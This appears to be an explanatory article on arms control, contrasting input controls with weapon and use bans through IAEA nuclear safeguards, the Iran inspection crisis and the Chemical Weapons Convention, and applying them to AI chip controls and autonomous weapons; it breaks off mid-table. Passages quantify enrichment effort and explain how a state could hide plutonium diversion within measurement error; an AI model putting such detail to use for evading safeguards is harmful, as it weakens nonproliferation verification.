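# Input controls and use prohibitions in arms control, and which of them suits AI

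## What is the difference between controlling a weapon's inputs and prohibiting the weapon or its use?

Arms control covers agreements between states to limit the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. States usually compete in weapons without any such limits. Limits would help most during periods such as arms races and wars, but that is also when rivals trust one another least.

Arms control agreements take two main forms. Some control what goes into a weapon. For example, inspectors count the uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear plants so that governments cannot secretly turn it into bombs. Others prohibit the weapon itself or some way of using it, as with the ban on firing lasers whose purpose is to blind. People have proposed both approaches for artificial intelligence (AI). Some want to limit the computer chips behind the most capable systems, and others want to prohibit weapons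 that choose their own targets.

### Where in a weapon's life each rule applies

A nerve-gas shell starts with ingredients that a chemical plant makes or buys, many of which also go into ordinary products. The same plant or another one combines them into the nerve agent and fills the shells. The army stores the shells in a depot and later issues some of them to artillery units, which may eventually fire them. Governments that want to prevent this can act at any stage. They can license the sale of the ingredients and inspect the plants that hold them, ban the filling of shells, order the depot emptied, limit the number of shells in it, or forbid the units to fire them.

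*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, sorts past agreements by the stage at which they restrict a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies at the earliest stage, because it aims to keep states from getting the technology behind nuclear weapons. The bans on landmines and on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives) don't restrict access to the technology, but they forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the number of weapons. The remaining agreements limit how armies may use a weapon in war or forbid its use entirely.

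Four terms describe the rules that matter most for AI:

- An input control is a rule on the materials, equipment, technology or production needed to make a weapon, or on trade in them. Example: a country without nuclear weapons that runs a power reactor must account for the fuel to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- A weapon-type ban forbids making, holding and using a whole class of weapon. Example: members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty may not produce, store or lay antipersonnel mines.
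- A use prohibition forbids employing a weapon, or employing it in a certain way, whoever owns it. Example: a 1995 protocol forbids armies to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.
- A hybrid regime bans a weapon and also monitors the inputs. Example: the Chemical Weapons Convention outlaws poison gas and sends inspectors into chemical plants.

The bans range from the broad Mine Ban Treaty to the narrow laser protocol. The Mine Ban Treaty covers use, stockpiling, production and transfer, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The laser protocol forbids only use and transfer, so a state could design, build and store a blinding laser without violating the protocol. The protocol also sets no technical limit, such as a maximum laser power. Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that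 whether the protocol covers a laser depends on the weapon's intended use.

Bans on a type of weapon belong with use prohibitions for most purposes, since both restrict the finished weapon and not its ingredients. No one inspects the explosives industry to enforce the Mine Ban Treaty, for example. Weapon bans and use prohibitions differ in peacetime, when a member of the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy its stocks, while a member of the protocol on blinding laser weapons need only refrain from transferring them.

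The NPT also combines input controls with a prohibition. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, so for most members it is a ban with input controls attached. It is still the standard case of input control because its inspectors focus on material in civilian plants and because five members still have the weapon.

### Dual use, verification and consent

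Input controls seldom prohibit dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, because no government would close its power stations or fertiliser works to stop somebody making a weapon from their contents. Instead, states permit the input and monitor it, and they may also offer something in return. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and finds that the IAEA supports its members in the peaceful use of nuclear energy, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical weapons treaty, does the same for chemistry. The paper treats this help as an incentive to join.

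Verification is how parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it. Inspection is the best-known method, but the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to verify the nuclear treaties of the 1970s, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty report on the destruction of their stocks without formal inspections. With any of these methods, the openness that assures a rival of a state's compliance may also show the rival where the state is weak, a problem that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

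The importance of verification is clearest in the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which ban comparable things. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons, and the world learned of it from defectors. The chemical treaty has inspectors, but Syria used chemical weapons while a member. Inspections therefore do not guarantee that members will comply, but they give the other members a way to discover cheating without relying on a defector.

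Input controls and prohibitions also need the consent of different parties. A use prohibition works only if the army that has the weapon chooses not to use it, whereas an input control can work against a state that never agreed to it, provided that the sellers cooperate. Supplier regimes, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, rely on this principle. In these regimes, exporting states agree to restrict sales of sensitive goods, usually without a treaty. The United States relied on the same principle in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China without China's agreement.

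Denying buyers the goods needed for a weapon stops working once they learn to make those goods at home. A use prohibition does not have this weakness, but nothing physical prevents a state from breaking it, and proof of a breach usually arrives after the harm. With an input control, proof can come earlier, as missing material or an undeclared plant, if anyone finds it.

### Why limits on numbers are a separate matter

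Some of the most famous arms control treaties let states keep a weapon but limit how many each may have, without restricting inputs or prohibiting anything outright. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011 (Good Authority, *Good to Know*) and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*).

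Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START* (Sobhan, 2026), published by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that the two countries faced no limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no negotiations under way to replace it. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

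Caps on numbers settle how many weapons rivals will tolerate in each other's hands, once both have the weapon and mean to keep it. They do not stop a third state from acquiring the weapon or govern its use in war. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the US–Russian treaties could have complicated rules because only two parties had to agree and because the rules limited building in peacetime, never conduct in battle. Those advantages are hard to reproduce, so the caps are a poor guide for a technology in many hands. A ceiling on computing power would also be a number, but it would limit an input and therefore belongs with the input controls.

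### Five regimes

Most of the evidence on input controls and prohibitions comes from five regimes. Arranged by date, they go roughly from controlling inputs to banning a weapon, with a hybrid of the two in the middle.

| Regime | Signed or adopted | What it restricts | Who checks | Legal status | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA safeguards | 1968 | Diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons; acquisition of the bomb by members that lack it | IAEA inspectors | Binding treaty | About 190 (the IAEA itself: 178) |
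| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Exports of certain missiles and of the technology for them | Each member's own export authorities | Non-binding arrangement | 35 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons; relevant chemicals in industry | OPCW inspectors | Binding treaty | 193 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | No inspection body | Binding protocol | More than 100 |
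| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines | No inspectors; members report on their own stocks | Binding treaty | 162 |

The IAEA and OPCW counts come from Wasil and colleagues (2024). The landmine figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026); it is for November 2026 and accounts for five recent withdrawals.

The column on legal status may be the least informative. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from their historical cases that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the non-binding missile regime has had some success.

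### What counts as success

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrains states in developing a weapon, in how many they produce, or in deploying or using it. They treat success as a matter of degree, since few agreements have no violations. That is a sensible definition, but a single scale combines outcomes that often differ. Four separate measures distinguish these outcomes.

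The natural test of input controls is whether fewer states acquire the weapon. It is also the hardest test to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. The controls may have stopped a country that has no bomb, or that country may never have wanted one.

Complying with a ban on use can be easy in peacetime and harder in war. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while they did, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Even when an army leaves a weapon unused, the ban may not be the reason. The army may fear retaliation in kind, or the weapon may not be very effective.

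One test of an arms control regime is whether it lasts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both restrained Washington and Moscow for years before collapsing. Age alone can mislead, however, because a regime can remain formally in force after parts of it have stopped working. In New START's last years, for example, inspections had stopped although the limits were still in place.

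An agreement's membership should be judged by whether it includes the states that own the weapon, could make it, or expect to fight with it. The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, but 35 states remain outside it, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* names China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among them. For a supplier regime, what matters is the share of production that its members control. A regime of 35 exporters could achieve more than a treaty with 150 members if those exporters made nearly everything on sale.

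### Compute and autonomous weapons

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or recognise a face in a photograph. Training the leading models takes thousands of chips running for weeks. The compute used to train them grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, according to figures that Lamberth and Scharre cite.

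People compare compute with nuclear material because chips are physical objects and a few countries control essential steps in making them. Lamberth and Scharre add that even leaky controls could work, since smuggled chips would be of little use except in very large numbers. The comparison is strongest for training, because inference needs far less compute and a trained model is a file that people can copy. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum despite the company's attempts to limit access.

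An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike or when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) cautions that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

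Autonomous weapons are usually compared with lasers and landmines, because the objection concerns what the weapon does in battle. The laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, whose members have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding, although the month before, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

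Lamberth and Scharre think that general attempts to stop AI from spreading are unlikely to succeed, because the technology is already widespread and has many civilian uses, and that a ban on all military AI is unworkable. They are more hopeful about controls on high-end chips and prohibitions on particular military applications. A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because an autonomous system can look the same from outside as an ordinary one, and its owner can change the software after an inspection.

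## How do nuclear safeguards turn control of a material into evidence of compliance?

No state can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nuclear safeguards therefore track these materials, and the materials a state could make them from, through every civilian plant that handles either. A government declares what it has, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration.

### Why the material is the point of control

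Uranium straight from a mine can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction. Weapon designers want roughly 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by separating uranium-235 from the other atoms, which behave the same way in chemical reactions and are little more than 1% heavier. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must cut it up, dissolve it and extract the plutonium by remote control behind thick shielding, a process called reprocessing.

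Enriching uranium and producing plutonium are both expensive. The United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget on the plants that made these materials, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs. Knowledge of bomb design has spread widely since then, so getting the material is still the main obstacle.

Civilian enrichment, however, does much of the separation needed for a bomb. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. A plant that makes fuel for power reactors, at up to 5% uranium-235, removes about 120 of the other 139. Removing only about 19 more brings the uranium to bomb grade. By the standard measure of separation effort, uranium at 5% has already had about two-thirds of the work needed for a weapon, and uranium at 60% has had well over nine-tenths.

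### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members give up the bomb and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

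Members without the bomb have complained for decades that the five have not kept their part. The right to civilian technology causes a different problem because it includes enrichment and reprocessing. A member can lawfully build up a stock that it could convert into weapons material within weeks, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Analysts use "breakout time" for how long a party would take, once it decided to cheat, to turn permitted holdings into the prohibited thing. Safeguards are meant to make sure that other governments learn of the attempt before it ends, but they cannot lengthen breakout time.

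### Declaration and accounting

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the IAEA and an NPT member without nuclear weapons, the government first sets up a national system of accounts for nuclear material. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where operators can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, including the layout and the route the material takes. Inspectors use the design to decide where to measure and put cameras, and they visit to confirm that the building matches it.

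Accounting is simplest at a power reactor. The fuel arrives in sealed assemblies, and inspectors can count them. Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it handle gases, powders and liquids instead, so operators must weigh, sample and analyse what they have. At the end of each accounting period they strike a balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

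Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg in its tanks and stores at the end. Ten kilograms are unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken it, or the difference may be only measurement error. This difference is rarely zero and can be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

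The amount of missing material that matters depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more). These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they exceed the smallest amount that can explode. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than the official quantity.

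Timing also matters, because a state that already has plutonium metal is closer to a bomb than one with a store of reactor fuel. The 2022 glossary estimates the time needed to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's 2001 edition sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a theft.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detection |
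|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to states for which the IAEA has not yet ruled out secret nuclear activity. The goal for metal is looser than the physics would suggest, because a state could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. The gap is somewhat smaller than this, since the ten days don't include the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

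### What accounting cannot see

Accounting works well for small stocks but badly for large flows. A reprocessing plant might handle 8 t of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. If its measurements were uncertain by 1%, its yearly balance would be uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The chance of catching a theft is even lower than that ratio suggests. According to the 2001 glossary, the IAEA usually sets its statistical tests so that a plant with nothing missing triggers an alarm no more than 5% of the time, since inspectors must investigate every alarm. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the alarm threshold has to be about 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a state that took nothing. The chance of detection would reach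 90%, which the glossary classes as high, only if the state took about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

More frequent balances help. If the operator calculates one every month, each covers about 670 kg and is uncertain by about 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. A theft of 8 kg within one month would then trigger the alarm about a third of the time. But a state can instead take a little each month, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Better instruments reduce measurement errors but do not eliminate them, and some errors repeat. A scale that always reads 1% high errs in the same direction every month, so its errors add up to 80 kg over the year.

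Inspectors supplement measurement with seals and cameras, a method known as containment and surveillance. Once they have measured a container of plutonium, they seal it, and they do not need to measure the contents again as long as the seal is intact. Cameras record whether anyone moves fuel out of a storage pond. Together, seals and cameras provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where verified material has been since inspectors last measured it. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the record has a gap that only a new measurement can close.

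The IAEA plans for deliberate deception. Its glossary lists ways a state might hide a theft: falsifying shipping records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for an inspection, or hiding the loss within the measurement error of a large plant. Seals and cameras counter some of these tricks, and simultaneous inspections can counter borrowing.

### Inspection and conclusion

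Inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports that the government sent to the IAEA, then check a random sample of the items. Portable detectors read the gamma rays and neutrons that uranium and plutonium emit, so inspectors can identify the material without opening the container. For greater precision, they send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories, where chemists dissolve them and measure the proportion of each isotope. The inspectors also test the operator's own instruments, because the operator could otherwise manipulate the measurements.

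The IAEA draws a conclusion for each state once a year, and the wording depends on how much it was able to check. The strongest, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must find no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hid nuclear material or activities elsewhere. A more limited conclusion covers only declared material.

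The IAEA's safeguards conclusions vary in scope, so a clean conclusion means little unless one knows what it covers. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that at the end of 2020 the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 72 states, while for 103 others with comprehensive agreements its conclusion covered only declared material. The conclusion is narrower still for states that accept safeguards only on particular plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, it covered only the items to which the IAEA had applied safeguards.

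### What inspectors missed

Safeguards on declared material can miss undeclared material, as became obvious in Iraq. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors mandated by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in buildings on the same site. One method used large electromagnets, which the United States had tried in the 1940s and abandoned as inefficient. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

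Better accounting would not have revealed the secret plants, because the accounts started from Iraq's own declaration. In 1993 the IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which aimed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The IAEA already had the power to make some of the reforms, such as having inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth to look for microscopic particles of uranium, whose isotopes show its level of enrichment. Reforms that needed new consent from each state became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997. States that accept it must report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and admit inspectors at short notice to places beyond their declared plants.

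The lesson from North Korea is almost the opposite, because inspectors there caught the lie. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, less than 100 g, on one occasion. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its reactor and put about 8,000 spent fuel rods under IAEA seal. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and said that it had reprocessed the rods. It tested a bomb in 2006. Because the rods had been under seal, other governments knew exactly how much material was at stake, but none was willing to accept the consequences of stopping its use.

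The first public warning about Iran's secret nuclear programme came from outside the inspection system. Wasil and colleagues recount that the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed the programme in 2002, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran replied that it had broken no rule at Natanz, because states then had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The IAEA had already drafted a stricter rule requiring states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, and Iran accepted that rule in 2003.

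In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest widely used version of IAEA safeguards, which combines a comprehensive agreement with the Additional Protocol. The older version repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although in every case the weapons programme was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. Baker also notes that inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, so safeguards are only partly responsible for this record.

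The finding covers only known cases, and a completely successful deception would not appear in the record. Some of the stronger system's clean record also comes from the kind of state that accepts it, since a government with a secret programme can decline the Additional Protocol. Syria had done so when Israel bombed its secret, unfinished reactor in 2007. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only at times. Still, now that more than 130 states have accepted the protocol, a state with large nuclear plants that stays out invites suspicion.

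### The suppliers and the centrifuge

Safeguards check what states do with nuclear technology, while a supplier regime tries to control who gets it. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on which nuclear equipment needs an export licence and on the conditions of sale, and apply these rules through their own laws. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added dual-use goods, such as special steels and precision machine tools, and decided that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2008 the group exempted India from that condition at the urging of the United States, which weakened the claim that the rules were the same for everyone.

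Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a determined buyer could get around the exporters. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in making gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. He took home designs and lists of suppliers, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. Later he sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries, some outside the group. In 2003 American and British officials had a ship stopped that was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

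R. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argues that export controls have a more basic weakness than smuggling. He concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that even developing countries may now be able to build basic centrifuges with their own engineers and fairly simple tools. If so, export controls and secrecy cannot hold back a state that wants the bomb, and policy should concentrate on why states want it.

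The size of the plants supports him. Enriching natural uranium to make one significant quantity takes about 5,000 units of separation work. Iran's first model of centrifuge did a little under one unit a year, so around 6,000 of them could make that quantity in a year. Iran's plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, had room for about 3,000. Starting from uranium already enriched to 5%, they could do the remaining third of the work in less than a year. A government today could hide a centrifuge plant far more easily than the American enrichment plant of 1945, which was half a mile long.

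The programmes that caused most alarm are weaker evidence for Kemp's view. Pakistan started from stolen designs, Iran and North Korea bought from Khan, and Iraq had help from German engineers. Libya bought parts for thousands of machines and never got a plant running. These governments might have bought because it was quicker, and might have managed alone eventually, but their choice suggests that building centrifuges without help was harder, or at least slower, than Kemp's history implies. Iran fits both accounts, since it needed Khan to begin with but later designed and built much better machines under heavy sanctions. Export controls seem to delay programmes by years, and they leave a trail of purchases for intelligence agencies to follow.

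### Iran since June 2025

Iran is now the hardest test of the safeguards system. A 2015 deal capped its enrichment at 3.67% and gave the IAEA far more access in exchange for sanctions relief. IAEA inspections confirmed that Iran initially kept to the deal, even after the United States withdrew in 2018, but it began to exceed the limits as American sanctions returned. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the stricter rule on new plants. From that month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges.

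Ordinary inspections continued. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran, which has always denied wanting a bomb, is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium at that level.

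On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. On the same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

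The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants and caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. It signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume, then declared it void in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February. At the start of June inspectors entered the Bushehr power station, one of the few places they have been able to visit since the attacks. They have had no access to the bombed sites.

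Iran argues that the attacks, and the threat of more, have made normal inspections legally untenable and physically impossible. The IAEA acknowledges that the situation is unprecedented, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Both sides have a point about access to bombed buildings. Iran's case is weaker for the written report on its uranium, which the agreement requires and which Iran can prepare without entering damaged tunnels.

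On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It was the first such referral in 20 years (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The IAEA cannot impose penalties, so the matter now depends on governments. After the 2006 referral, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any action by the council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls council action unlikely. Iran's president said later in September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

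The IAEA sent its next report to member states on 13 November. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA wrote that it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that inspectors had meant to visit in June 2025, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. The IAEA also could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. According to Arab News, it urged Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let the inspectors return.

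Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports that inspectors were in Iranian plants almost daily before the attacks. By November they had gone some 17 months without verifying a uranium stock whose diversion they aim to detect within one month. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb. The uranium may lie under rubble, and the IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. But inspectors can no longer provide the assurance that safeguards are meant to give, and if they return, they will have to find and measure the stock again.

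### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine states have them today: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and later built them, and it left the treaty first. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. No state is known to have made a bomb from safeguarded material while it remained in the treaty. That is a strong record, but governments determined to have the bomb had good reason not to join.

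Many of the countries that Kennedy had in mind had reasons to forgo nuclear weapons that did not come from safeguards. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both began work toward a weapon but stopped under pressure from Washington, on which their defence depended. That pressure did more to stop them than inspections did. Sweden and Switzerland considered the bomb and decided that it would not make them safer. Most other countries never had an enemy that would have justified the expense.

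Safeguards helped governments that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons convince their neighbours that they were doing so. Argentina and Brazil were rivals that had each developed enrichment outside IAEA safeguards. After both returned to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants and opened all of them to the IAEA. The political decision came first, but inspections then let each government check that the other was keeping to it.

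## How does the chemical weapons treaty join a ban to controls on ingredients?

Poison gas has no ingredient as rare as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plastics manufacturers use phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War, and waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine. One ingredient of mustard gas is also used in ballpoint ink. Governments could not outlaw such chemicals, but if they outlaw only the finished weapons, they cannot tell whether a neighbour's ink factories are making ink or mustard gas.

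The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and monitors the chemical industry. It replaced a much more limited rule that had just failed badly in Iraq.

### Iraq's gas war

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas in war, but not its manufacture or storage. Iraq had belonged to the protocol for half a century when it began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983, and it later added nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that gas had been used. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not punish Iraq, partly because several governments feared an Iranian victory more. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht, and in March 1988 they gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, killing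 as many as 5,000 people. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had used about 2,500 tonnes of chemical agents during the war.

Iraq made much of that gas with ordinary imports. Foreign companies sold it chemicals and factory equipment, some supposedly for making pesticides. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied more than 1,000 tonnes of the mustard gas ingredient that also goes into ink. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, long after the war had ended.

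### A ban defined by purpose

The treaty forbids chemical weapons at every stage from development to use, and members must destroy any they have. The definition of a chemical weapon in the treaty text published by the OPCW includes every toxic chemical, and every ingredient of one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

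A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine, for protection against gas, for military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and for law enforcement, including riot control.

Under this rule, a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but the same chlorine in a cylinder that a helicopter crew intends to drop on a village is a chemical weapon. Quantity can also reveal a prohibited purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government could not plausibly claim that it held a hundred tonnes for that purpose.

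The rule also covers a new poison from the day a chemist first makes it, whereas a list covers the poison only after governments agree to add it. The treaty has lists, but under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* they only identify which chemicals the inspectors monitor and do not define chemical weapons.

This distinction mattered in March 2018, when someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came across the discarded poison in a perfume bottle, died in July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, but the treaty's lists did not include these agents. The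 attack was still a use of chemical weapons under the general-purpose criterion.

In November 2019 the members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to the strictest list, effective June 2020. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first change to the lists since the treaty entered into force. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not among them.

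Navalny recovered but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that their investigations had found he was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that is also not on the lists. Russia rejects the accusation. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then head of the organisation, replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

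### The three schedules

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by their danger as weapons and their value to industry. A plant that handles more than a set amount in a year must declare it, and a plant that handles a larger amount can be inspected.

| Category | What it contains | Declaration above | Inspection above |
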